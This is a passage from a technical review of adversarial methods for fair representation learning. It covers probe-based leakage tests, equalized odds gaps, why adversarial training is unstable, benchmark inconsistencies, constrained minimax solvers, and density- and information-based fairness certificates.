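Neither the adversary's capacity nor its weight had a consistent effect on leakage. An adversary with 8,000 units reduced the leakage of gender but increased that of age, and halving the standard weight reduced the leakage of age. Some of this is noise, because with 10,000 test tweets each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The table also has only one result per setting, so it does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

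Using five adversaries was the only change that reduced leakage in all three cases, and it lowered accuracy on the main task by 0.9 to 2.4 points. In this design the adversaries' losses add up, so five adversaries can put up to five times as much pressure on the encoder as one. Extra weight alone does not explain the result, though, because training on sentiment failed with a single adversary at a weight of 5. Training also failed with ten adversaries. Even the best result for race, 54.8%, allows an equalized odds gap of at least 0.19.

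The pattern was similar on a skewed version of the data, in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe on balanced data so that it could not score well by detecting sentiment. Its accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. The probe was more accurate than that with larger adversaries (63.8% to 69.4%) and with two adversaries (70.8%), but less accurate with five (58.6%). Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding hidden layers and adding dropout did not help.

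Elazar and Goldberg advise against trusting the adversary's score and recommend checking every encoder with a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data.

### Rescaling the representation

Even a separately trained probe can miss information that is easy to recover. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) tested two adversarial methods on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Roy and Boddeti's MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uncertain. Adversarial Forgetting uses a second encoder to produce a mask that blocks parts of the representation. The adversaries and the probes all had one hidden layer of 50 units.

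Probes trained on the raw representations could not predict sex. Gupta and colleagues then applied standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the same kind of probe could predict sex easily. Many people routinely scale their data before training a classifier, so an ordinary user could uncover the hidden information without trying.

Scaling the inputs adds no information and does not make the probe more powerful. The first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, so it could do the scaling itself with the right weights. The training adversary could therefore have represented the successful probe exactly, but its training did not find those weights.

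A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose two thirds of the people are men, and $z$ is −0.001 for every man and +0.001 for every woman. An adversary with a single sigmoid unit and the log loss soon learns the overall share of women, but it cannot classify any woman correctly until its weight on $z$ reaches about 550. After standard scaling, a weight of about 0.5 is enough. The Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, which Gupta and colleagues used for most methods, the adversary would need about 500,000 steps on the raw values and about 500 on the scaled ones. Until then its accuracy would stay at 67%, and the encoder would appear to have hidden sex completely.

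Small differences in scale can't be the whole explanation, because the results hardly changed when Gupta and colleagues added batch normalization to the adversary. Batch normalization rescales a layer's inputs within each minibatch, so it should have corrected those differences.

### Attacks on three methods on Adult

*Fair Normalizing Flows* tests the same two methods and LAFTR on Adult. For each method, the table compares an adversary like the one used in training with a stronger attack on the finished representation. The last column converts the attack's accuracy into the demographic parity gap that a hostile user could produce by using the attack's guesses as decisions.

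| Method | Accuracy for income | Training adversary | Attack | Type of attack | Possible demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | Larger network | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | Preprocessing | 0.70 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | Preprocessing | 0.49 |

The conversion assumes the attack figures are balanced accuracies, as the paper's appendix indicates. The 50.00% for MaxEnt-ARL is consistent with this, since always guessing "man" would give an ordinary accuracy of about 67%. For comparison, an ordinary income classifier on Adult has a demographic parity gap below 0.2.

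LAFTR's training adversary had one hidden layer of 8 units, and the attack on it used three layers of 200. The other two attacks used the kind of preprocessing Gupta and colleagues proposed. The paper classes all three attacks as coming from outside the family of adversaries used in training. If the preprocessing was standard scaling, that classification is right only for LAFTR, because the adversaries used to train the other two methods could have represented the attacks on them. A larger adversary might therefore have helped LAFTR, while the other two methods needed better training.

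LAFTR's result has two further limits as evidence about equalized odds. The encoder was LAFTR's version for demographic parity, whose adversary does not receive the income label. It was also leaking before the attack. Its own small adversary reached 72.05%, which the owner could have noticed during training, and the larger network added 12.5 points. The paper does not test whether the attacks work among people with the same income label, and it gives no equalized odds gap for the three methods.

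### Two tests from 2026

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from the activity of their genes, while an adversary tried to predict each animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset. The adversary was strong, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and five updates for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. Yet logistic regression, a very simple probe with no hidden layer, recovered these attributes from the finished representation to a considerable extent. Recovery mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose from 0 to 50, but not steadily.

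Paul and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The more plausible is that a representation that predicts age will also reveal something about any attribute correlated with age. The other, limited adversary capacity, seems unlikely because the adversary was far larger than the probe.

They also measured how much the average error in predicted age varied between tissues in one dataset. This variation fell as the weight rose, but could increase again at high weights. They attribute the increase to the loss of useful biological information. There is no equalized odds gap to report because age is a number rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

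*Accuracy Is Not Enough* tests disparities between groups of people more directly. At an adversarial weight of 1, the adversary's loss ended within 0.005 nats of chance, but disparities between groups of students did not fall significantly. The paper measures these disparities with ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. On a British mathematics platform, the ABROCA between students eligible for free school meals and other students ranged from 0.018 to 0.023 across four network designs, both before and after adversarial training. On data from the Open University, the ABROCA between men and women did not improve for three of the designs. For the fourth, it fell from 0.019 to 0.004, which was not statistically significant, and the model's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

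The paper reports the equalized odds gap only for the models trained without any fairness measure, so the adversary's effect on the gap is unknown. For those models, the gap in its max form was about 0.09 for free school meals and at most 0.017 for gender.

The adversary may have missed information, as Elazar and Goldberg's did. The audit did not train a new probe on the finished representation, so the adversary's near-chance loss doesn't show that the information was gone. Another likely reason, which would apply even to a perfect adversary, is that the models were less accurate for students eligible for free school meals, with an AUC about two points lower. An adversary that does not receive the outcome cannot detect a difference in accuracy.

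For example, suppose half of each group has $Y = 1$ and half has $Z = 1$, but $Z$ matches the outcome for 80% of group 0 and only 70% of group 1. No probe can use $Z$ alone to tell the groups apart. But a classifier that outputs $Z$ has false positive and false negative rates of 0.2 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, so its equalized odds gap, the sum of the two differences, is 0.2. The paper suggests similar causes, such as noisier labels for some groups, which hiding group membership cannot fix.

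### Recoverable information and the equalized odds gap

The same example refutes a claim in the appendix to Elazar and Goldberg's paper. They argue that, on balanced data like theirs, equalized odds must hold if no probe can recover the group from the representation. They prove that the groups' rates of positive predictions are equal when summed over the two labels, but then assume that the rates are equal for each label. In the example, the sums are equal, at $0.2 + 0.8$ and $0.3 + 0.7$, but the individual rates are not. So even if the best possible probe fails to recover the group, a small gap isn't guaranteed unless the probe was trained and tested within each label.

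Even if a probe can recover the group from $Z$, a classifier trained on $Z$ may have no equalized odds gap. Suppose $Z$ consists of two numbers, the true outcome and the group. A probe would recover the group perfectly, and a hostile user could produce a gap of 2. But a user who wants accurate predictions would use only the true outcome and have no gap.

Real encoders can behave like this to some extent. In a 2021 experiment by Han, Baldwin and Cohn, a single adversary halved the equalized odds gap but barely hid race from a linear probe. Iterative null-space projection hid race much better but left a larger gap. An owner choosing between them by probe accuracy would have picked the projection. That would still make sense if the owner feared hostile users, since the gap of an ordinary classifier does not show what they could do.

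How often ordinary classifiers use the hidden information depends partly on their capacity. Gupta and colleagues trained several kinds of income classifier on scaled representations of the Adult dataset, without adding a fairness term or trying to make the classifiers discriminate. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how much of the achievable range of accuracy and demographic parity it covered, where higher is better.

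| Method | Logistic regression | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.025 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.303 |

All three adversarial methods did worse with more flexible classifiers. LAFTR's score fell by more than half from logistic regression to the random forest, because the more flexible models made less fair predictions from the same representations. Gupta and colleagues' method, which limits information about the group without an adversary, lost almost nothing with the random forest but a fifth of its score with two hidden layers, so not all of the decline is specific to adversarial training. These results are the clearest evidence that hidden information can affect users who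 are not looking for it, but they concern demographic parity, not equalized odds.

Other studies measure both recovery and disparity but leave the link between recovery and equalized odds unclear. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) reports the difference in true positive rates for each class, which for two classes covers both parts of the equalized odds gap. It also reports how well a linear probe recovers the group, but not separately for each label. It combines the results into one score, in which accuracy counts for half, the difference in true positive rates for a quarter and two measures of recovery for an eighth each. A method can therefore improve its score by hiding the group better, even if its errors remain just as unequal. *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) plots recovery against the difference in overall accuracy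 between groups. That difference can be small when the equalized odds gap is large, as it was for the COMPAS score.

Research on language models also gives reason to measure bias inside a model separately from fairness in the tasks people use it for. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compares the two kinds of measure across 19 models and finds that they do not necessarily correlate. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, stress the need to align the training objective with the final fairness target.

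None of these studies both trains a separate probe for each label and reports the equalized odds gap of ordinary classifiers. An owner could do both with little extra work. After scaling the frozen representation, the owner would train several kinds of probes separately on people with $Y=0$ and people with $Y=1$, then test them on new data. The best balanced accuracies for the two labels would give a lower limit on the gap that a hostile user could produce. Classifiers of the same kinds, trained to predict the outcome, would show how much of that gap indifferent users produce.

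## Why does the same method give different gaps in different runs and benchmarks?

Adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge. Each network changes the problem the other has to solve, so a different random seed, learning rate or number of training steps can change the equalized odds gap. Benchmarks also differ in data preparation, tuning and which saved model is reported. Together, these differences can affect the gap as much as the choice of method.

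### Why training may not settle

The objective scores the encoder against the best possible adversary. If there is only one best adversary, the gradient it passes back is the gradient of the true objective, by Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimization. In practice, the adversary trains for only one or a few steps per encoder update, so the encoder follows the gradient of an outdated adversary.

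Several adversaries can also tie for best. Suppose again that group 0 has $z = 0$ and group 1 is split between $-1$ and $+1$. Under the group-normalized L1 loss, a single sigmoid unit does equally well with its threshold at 0.5 or at $-0.5$. The first threshold pushes the encoder to move the people at $+1$, and the second pushes it to move those at $-1$. Once the encoder has moved the people on one side, the adversary may switch to the other.

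Training can also cycle. Let $z = wx + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is $+1$ in group 1 and $-1$ in group 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The adversary is a linear critic with output $uz$, so the groups' average outputs differ by $2uw$. The encoder is trained to lower this difference and the adversary to raise it. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step changes $w$ by $-0.1u$ and $u$ by $+0.1w$. The table starts from $w = 1$ and $u = 0$. Its last column assumes the groups differ in the same way within each label.

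| Step | $w$ | $u$ | Adversary's score, $2uw$ | Largest possible equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 1.52 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The adversary's score is close to zero in all four rows, while the possible gap swings between almost nothing and three quarters of its maximum. An owner would release a nearly fair representation by stopping at step 16, but a very unfair one by stopping at step 32. The swings also grow, because each step multiplies $w^2 + u^2$ by 1.01. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, they circle the fair solution without spiralling outward or reaching it.

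The extragradient method makes this toy game converge to the fair solution. Each player first takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and uses that gradient to move from its original position. This multiplies $w^2 + u^2$ by about 0.990 per step, so after 1,000 steps the distance from the fair solution has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value. With ordinary simultaneous steps, the distance would have grown about 145-fold.

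Another difficulty is that the objective for real encoders and classifiers is not convex. Reversing the sign of every $z$ and of the classifier's weights changes none of the predictions, so every good solution has an equally good mirror image. Halfway between the two, the classifier's weights are all zero and it is useless. Training therefore has to move toward one solution or the other, and it can stall at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction would still improve the objective.

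The log loss passes almost no gradient back to the encoder when the adversary is nearly certain of the group, so an adversary that is strong at the optimum can still be of little use during training.

### Learning rates, extra steps and warm-up

The toy game also shows what a separate learning rate can do. If the critic is replaced by an adversary with the log loss and equal groups, its loss has some curvature near the fair solution, because the noise punishes large values of $u$. For small $u$ and $w$, the adversary's gain over chance is approximately

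$$\tfrac12 uw - \tfrac18 u^2(1 + w^2).$$

The second term damps the cycle, so training spirals inward. Let $k$ be the adversary's learning rate divided by the encoder's. As long as $k$ is below 16, the swings die out at a rate proportional to $k$, and from 16 upward they disappear. The fivefold rate that Parikh and colleagues gave their adversary would make this game settle five times as fast as equal rates. (The calculation leaves out the classifier and assumes small, plain gradient steps.)

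Extra adversary steps serve the same purpose. Warm-up can mean training the adversary alone for a while, so that its first gradients are informative, or raising the adversarial weight gradually, so that the encoder learns something useful before it has to hide group membership.

There is little evidence that these techniques work. In the experiments described above, Elazar and Goldberg's head starts and restarts did not reduce leakage, Edwards and Storkey's rule for pausing a player sometimes helped, and Paul and colleagues' extra adversary steps did not stop a simple probe. None of them measured the equalized odds gap while varying only the training schedule.

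### A hundred runs on a problem with a known answer

On real data it is hard to tell whether an encoder failed to find a fair and accurate representation or none existed. *Fair Normalizing Flows* removes this doubt with a synthetic problem. Each person is a point $(x_1, x_2)$. Group 0 forms two round clusters, centred on $(-3, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, and group 1 forms two centred on $(-3, -3)$ and $(3, -3)$. The label is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign.

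The solution is to leave group 0 unchanged and reverse both signs for group 1, which places group 1's clusters exactly on top of group 0's. Reversing both signs also preserves the label, so the groups match within each label too, and every classifier trained on the result has an equalized odds gap of zero. Predicting 1 whenever $z_1 > 0$ is right for 99.9% of people, so closing the gap sacrifices almost no accuracy here.

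One experiment ran adversarial training with 100 random seeds and measured how often the group could be recovered from each representation. For a fair representation, the rate would be 50%. Training was unstable and rarely reached that rate, even though the problem had only two dimensions and a solution that can be written in one line.

This is good evidence that the training procedure itself can fail, but it doesn't show how often it fails on real data. The alternative method, which succeeded reliably in the same test, used a separate encoder for each group. That makes this solution easy to represent, because each encoder only has to keep or reverse the signs, while a single ordinary network has to learn which to do for each group. The test also measured recovery, not the gap of ordinary classifiers.

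### What FFB measured

In the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*), Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) tried to compare fairness methods under shared conditions, running 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. (This is a different team from Han, Baldwin and Cohn.) Two of the methods use an adversary trained by gradient reversal, which reads the classifier's predictions in AdvDebias and the representation in LAFTR. The other methods include direct penalties on the gap and HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and group without an adversary.

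HSIC gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. AdvDebias's results were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off, and raising its adversarial weight did not reliably make it fairer. The plots of its demographic parity gap during training have a scale that goes up to four times the gap of an ordinary classifier, while the scales for the other methods stop at about the size of that gap. LAFTR, however, had the most stable fairness of the methods tested.

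These findings concern demographic parity. The main plots of accuracy against equalized odds include only an ordinary classifier and two direct penalties, so they don't show how either adversarial method affected the equalized odds gap.

The benchmark shows how much the gap varies when no fairness measure is applied. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten trials, each with a new data split and a new seed.

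| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 0.142 ± 0.031 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.1% ± 1.1 | 0.290 ± 0.067 |
| German credit, age | 75.2% ± 2.2 | 0.180 ± 0.107 |
| American Community Survey income, race | 82.4% ± 0.1 | 0.097 ± 0.007 |

The gaps appear to be sums of the differences in true and false positive rates. On Adult, the difference in true positive rates accounts for 0.079, and the total is close to the 0.149 that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell found without an adversary. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed across trials, those from two runs of the same ordinary classifier differ on average by about 0.035 on Adult and 0.075 on COMPAS. With only one run per method, such a difference could easily look like an improvement.

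Much of this variation may come from the test data rather than from training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's test set has 590 high-earning women, so chance alone would give the gap a standard deviation of about 0.02. The spread is smallest on the survey dataset, which has 195,665 rows, and largest on German credit, which has 1,000. Running more seeds on one fixed split would not reveal this error, because every run would use the same test set.

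### How the claim about instability changed

The first version of *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) listed eight takeaways. One was that adversarial debiasing methods "exhibit instability" and that fairness constraints might be more promising. The final version lists four takeaways and omits that one, but it keeps the paragraph on instability in the body, word for word. It also still names adversarial debiasing as the exception to the rule that a method's main setting controls the trade-off.

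The change therefore made the claim less prominent without withdrawing it. That paragraph's heading is also broader than the evidence, because the scattered results come from AdvDebias. The warning does not seem to apply to LAFTR, which is more relevant to an owner who plans to release a representation.

FFB's training schedule raises another doubt. An appendix to Han, Chi and colleagues' revised version (2023) lists a learning rate of 0.01, divided by ten every 50 steps, for 150 steps. Another appendix gives a starting rate of 0.001, halved every 50 steps until it falls below 0.00001, but that would take 350 steps, so the first description fits the published curves better. They recommend stopping once the learning rate is low because the fairness measures are then stable. But FFB uses the Adam optimizer, whose steps shrink with the learning rate, so about 90% of the possible movement happens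 in the first 50 steps. After that, the curves would flatten whether or not the two networks had found a solution.

### The same name for different experiments

Three papers in this field report results for LAFTR on Adult, but they trained it very differently.

| | Madras and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | FFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Hidden layers of 8 units | Encoder of 60 units, adversary of 50 | Two layers of 256 units |
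| Length of training | 1,000 epochs | 100 epochs, or about 5,900 steps | 150 steps |
| Adversarial weights | 0.1 to 4 | 0.1 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Classifier tested | A new one, trained on the frozen representation | Apparently the one trained with the encoder | The one trained with the encoder |

If each of FFB's steps is one minibatch, its adversary processed about 150,000 records on Adult, or three to five passes through the data. On COMPAS, with minibatches of 32, it processed 4,800 records, fewer than the dataset contains. LAFTR may have looked stable because such short runs gave its networks little time to start oscillating. Short runs also give the adversary little time to become strong.

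Data preparation also differs between papers. Han, Chi and colleagues note that five well-known papers report accuracies on Adult from about 0.68 to 0.85, and they blame inconsistent preprocessing and data splits. Those inconsistencies probably explain part of the range, but the methods in the five papers also differ and lose different amounts of accuracy in exchange for fairness. The two lowest figures, 0.68 and 0.70, are below the 0.75 that a classifier gets by predicting a low income for everybody. A gap from either of those papers is therefore weak evidence about a method that keeps 85% accuracy.

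### Solvers that keep the adversary competent

If unstable training is the problem, a better optimization algorithm might help. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints*, propose one called SPACO and test it on adversarial debiasing. They add a limit on the adversary's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_\varphi\ \big\{ L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) - \beta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \varphi)\ :\ L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, \varphi) \le \kappa \big\}.$$

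Here $\theta$ is the predictor, $\varphi$ the adversary, $\beta$ the adversarial weight and $\kappa$ the highest loss the adversary may have. The aim is to stop the predictor from adapting to a weak adversary.

For a given predictor, the best adversary is the one with the lowest loss, so it meets the limit $\kappa$ on the adversary's loss if any adversary does. The limit therefore does not change which adversary is best, and any benefit must come from the path that training takes. SPACO subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(L_{\text{adv}} - \kappa)^2$ whenever the loss is above the limit, which has the same effect on the gradients as raising the adversarial weight from $\beta$ to $\beta + \rho(L_{\text{adv}} - \kappa)$. With the initial settings $\beta = 4$, $\rho = 20$ and $\kappa = 0.65$, an adversary with a loss of 0.75 learns as if the weight were 6. The penalty also increases the predictor's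 incentive to raise the adversary's loss by the same factor, because the predictor and adversary share one objective.

The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. The predictor was a pretrained image network, and the adversary was a small neural network. Values are means and standard deviations over three runs.

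| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 96.0% ± 0.0 | 0.188 ± 0.003 | 0.506 ± 0.016 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 91.3% ± 1.5 | 0.080 ± 0.023 | 0.273 ± 0.021 |
| SPACO | 90.8% ± 0.3 | 0.057 ± 0.010 | 0.076 ± 0.020 |

SPACO's equalized odds gap is less than a third of that of ordinary adversarial debiasing at nearly the same accuracy. This difference is far too large to be noise between runs, but the difference in demographic parity is less than two standard errors. SPACO's accuracy and demographic parity gap also changed more smoothly during training. The paper describes its equalized odds measure only as a disparity in true and false positive rates, so it could be the sum or the max form.

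It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the constraint. Cao and colleagues compared SPACO with Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method, which uses a different update. They tuned that method over five weights from 0.1 to 0.9, while SPACO used a weight of 4. Running SPACO at the same weight without the constraint would have isolated the constraint's effect. The algorithm's convergence theory doesn't answer the question either, because it requires the objective to be concave in the adversary's parameters, which isn't the case for a neural network adversary.

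In another experiment, on image generation, Cao and colleagues instead restrain the adversary, a discriminator that tells real images from generated ones, to keep it from becoming dominant too early. On a standard set of small images, a measure of distance from real images (lower is better) fell from 35.3 without SPACO's limit to 18.8 with it. Keeping the adversary strong helped in one experiment and restraining it helped in the other, which supports the view that an adversary can be too weak or too strong for good training.

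### Does faster convergence bring a smaller gap?

Cao and colleagues also ran SPACO on Adult against two other solvers, for 100 seconds each. It matched the accuracy of LEN, the better-performing of the two, with smaller demographic parity and equalized odds gaps. These smaller gaps are hard to interpret because an adversary that always predicts the proportion of men in Adult has a loss of 0.632, already below the limit of 0.65. If the adversary has a constant term, it can make this prediction, and the limit cannot change the solution. The paper describes this game as convex-concave and regularized, so every solver should eventually reach the same classifier with the same gap. Different gaps after 100 seconds would then mean that at least one solver had not finished, and SPACO's smaller gap might have been temporary.

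In *ALDER*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own solver on nearly the same problem. The solver uses trial steps like extragradient's, with added damping. The predictor had one hidden layer of four units, and the adversary had three weights, one each for the predicted probability, the true label and a constant. Like other linear adversaries, this one can miss differences that run in opposite directions for the two labels. The limit on its loss was 0.69, barely stricter than 0.693, the loss of an adversary that gives everybody a probability of 50%.

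The team measured the KKT residual, which is zero when neither player can improve by a small step, the constraint holds, and a technical condition linking the two is met. ALDER reached the target residual about as fast as one older solver and faster than two others. The team did not report accuracy or any fairness gap.

A small residual does not guarantee a good solution. Cao and colleagues construct a two-dimensional problem in which a point satisfies the KKT conditions but is not even a local optimum, and three earlier solvers often converged to it. Even at a true optimum, the gap would depend on what the adversary can detect. So although SPACO's tests show smaller gaps, they don't establish that faster convergence caused them. ALDER's tests show convergence but did not measure the gap.

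### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should get the same tuning budget. FFB tried 15 settings for HSIC, 14 for AdvDebias and 10 for LAFTR, and used one learning rate for all of them. That puts adversarial methods at a disadvantage, since their results also depend on how fast the adversary learns relative to the encoder. ALDER gave every solver the same amount of computing time for tuning, which is fairer because the time can be used on the settings that matter for each method.

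Gaps are comparable only at similar accuracy, because even a crude method can shrink the gap if lower accuracy is acceptable. For example, replacing a random share $q$ of a classifier's predictions with 0 multiplies both differences in error rates by $1 - q$. On Adult, replacing half the predictions would cut the ordinary classifier's gap from 0.142 to 0.071 and its accuracy from 85% to about 80%. A method that halves the gap is only worth using if its accuracy is clearly higher than that.

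Smaller improvements take more runs to demonstrate. If the gaps vary between runs as much as FFB found for ordinary classifiers, showing a 0.02 difference between two methods at two standard errors takes about 20 independent runs per method on Adult and about 90 on COMPAS. Testing both methods on the same splits would reduce these numbers because part of the noise would cancel out. Adversarial methods may need more runs if their training adds more variation.

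Researchers have to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, in advance. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of 20 independent measurements is on average 0.056 below the true value, even when all 20 checkpoints are equally fair. Madras and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing checkpoints on validation data and reporting results on test data. On CelebA, Cao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the smallest demographic parity gap among those with at least 90% accuracy. Because they did not select on the equalized odds gap, their reported value for it is less prone to this bias than their demographic parity gap.

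## Can the gap be bounded without relying on the training adversary?

The gap can be bounded without relying on the training adversary, but most published bounds cover demographic parity, not equalized odds. Bounding the equalized odds gap requires the distance between the groups' representations within each label, so whoever computes it needs to know the labels and have enough people in all four combinations of group and label.

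### Encoders that can run backwards

With an ordinary encoder, nobody can calculate how probable a given $z$ is in each group. *Fair Normalizing Flows* removes this obstacle by using normalizing flows, neural networks that can be inverted exactly. One flow, $f_0$, encodes people in group 0 and another, $f_1$, encodes people in group 1, so the owner must know everyone's group. If $p_a(x)$ is the density of records in group $a$, the density of $z$ in that group is

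$$p_{Z_a}(z) = p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. For example, a flow that doubles a single number halves its density.

The best possible adversary then needs no training. It computes each group's density at $z$ and guesses the group with the higher one. Its balanced accuracy is $(1+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the whole groups' distributions of $Z$. This rule gives a yes-or-no answer and has no useful gradient, so encoder training instead minimizes the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the groups, whose sum is at least $4\Delta^2$.

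For categorical data, the best invertible encoder gives the most common record in each group the same code, does the same for the second most common, and so on. Suppose three possible records have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in group 0, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in group 1. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4. After encoding, the code probabilities in group 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the distance falls to 0.1. This matching can pair records with opposite outcomes, which greatly reduces accuracy. A second encoder therefore pairs only records with the same predicted outcome, and the method chooses between the two encoders at random, with odds that set the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

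Based on the estimated densities, no adversary could predict sex from the resulting representation of Adult with more than 61.12% accuracy. A trained adversary reached 59.56%. Stronger attacks on LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL had reached about 85%. Accuracy in predicting income was 84.43%, about the same as an ordinary network's on the same features.

The cap did little harm to accuracy because it is loose for ordinary users. A balanced accuracy of 61.12% allows a demographic parity gap of up to 0.22, which is more than the 0.17 to 0.19 of ordinary income classifiers on Adult. The representation mainly restrains hostile users. Stricter limits can reduce accuracy far more. On a dataset about crime rates in US communities, where the outcome is closely related to race, cutting the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

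### How far to trust the density estimates

The owner never knows $p_0$ and $p_1$ exactly. If each estimate is within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth in total variation, the true distance exceeds the calculated one by at most $\epsilon$, but *Fair Normalizing Flows* says that computing $\epsilon$ is often intractable. It instead trains networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and finds that their accuracy stays within the bounds. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the bounds correct, because a trained network can only show that a bound is wrong.

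Good density estimates also require simple data. To make estimation easier, the team dropped features before training, which lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 85.0% to 84.4% on Adult and from 80.1% to 76.1% on Heritage Health. This loss is in addition to the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness, and it doesn't appear in a comparison that starts from the reduced data.

The distance calculated in *Fair Normalizing Flows* ignores $Y$, so it bounds only demographic parity, although the paper presents it as a bound on equalized odds too. The paper's plotted equalized odds results are measurements, not guarantees. The formula could bound equalized odds if the owner estimated a separate density for each combination of group and label and passed it through the same flow. On Adult, the estimate for high-earning women would then come from the fewest people's data and probably be the least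 reliable.

Another drawback of invertibility is that anyone who has both flows can turn $z$ back into two candidate records, one for each group. If they also know one of the person's original features, such as occupation, they can check which candidate matches it. The bound does not cover users with such outside information.

### Limiting the information about the group

Mutual information, $I(Z;A)$, measures how much $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the group. Gupta and colleagues proved that for any classifier that uses only $Z$,

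$$I(Z;A) \ge g(\pi, \Delta_{DP}),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people in group 1, $\Delta_{DP}$ is the classifier's demographic parity gap, and $g$ is a convex function that increases with the gap. A limit on mutual information is therefore a limit on the gap, whatever model the user trains. Earlier methods had also penalized mutual information, but they relied on the fact that processing $Z$ cannot add information about $A$, which does not by itself limit the gap.

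$I(Z;A)$ equals the best adversary's improvement over chance under the log loss, so the inequality derived earlier for that improvement also applies to $I(Z;A)$. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 on Adult requires a very small $I(Z;A)$, no more than about 0.0044 nats, or 0.7% of the total uncertainty about sex.

The theorem covers only demographic parity, but the same inequality bounds the equalized odds gap if the owner measures the information between $Z$ and $A$ separately within each label. Equalized odds requires $I(Z;A \mid Y)$ to be small. The training objective contains a different conditional term, $I(Y;Z \mid A)$, which rewards the encoder for predicting the outcome within each group.

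Mutual information is hard to compute, so Gupta and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid A).$$

They bound the first part from above by comparing the distribution of $Z$ for each record with a standard normal distribution. They bound the second from below with a contrastive test, which measures how well a network can match a record to its own $z$ among those of other people in the same group. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives an upper bound on $I(Z;A)$ without an adversary. By default, however, they count the second part twice because this worked better in practice, so the quantity that training minimizes can be lower than the true mutual information. An owner who wants a guarantee would have to recalculate the bound with the second part counted once.

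It did well as a training method, scoring about twice as high as LAFTR with a one-hidden-layer classifier in the comparison on Adult described earlier, but it is less useful as a certificate. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* reports an attempt to build a guarantee on mutual information, in which the bound was too loose to leave a useful representation.

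### Certificates from a sample

*FARE*, by Jovanović and colleagues, makes the distance easy to estimate by restricting the encoder to a finite number of outputs. For each output, the best adversary simply predicts the group in which that output is more common, and the owner can estimate these frequencies by counting.

Fewer outputs give a more precise estimate but preserve less information. With $k$ outputs and $n$ people in a group, a standard inequality gives a 97.5% chance that the estimated distribution is within $\sqrt{(k\ln 2 + \ln 40)/(2n)}$ of the true one in total variation. For the roughly 560 high-earning women in Adult's test set, this margin is 0.08 with 5 outputs, 0.10 with 10 and 0.26 with 100. The error for men adds to this margin.

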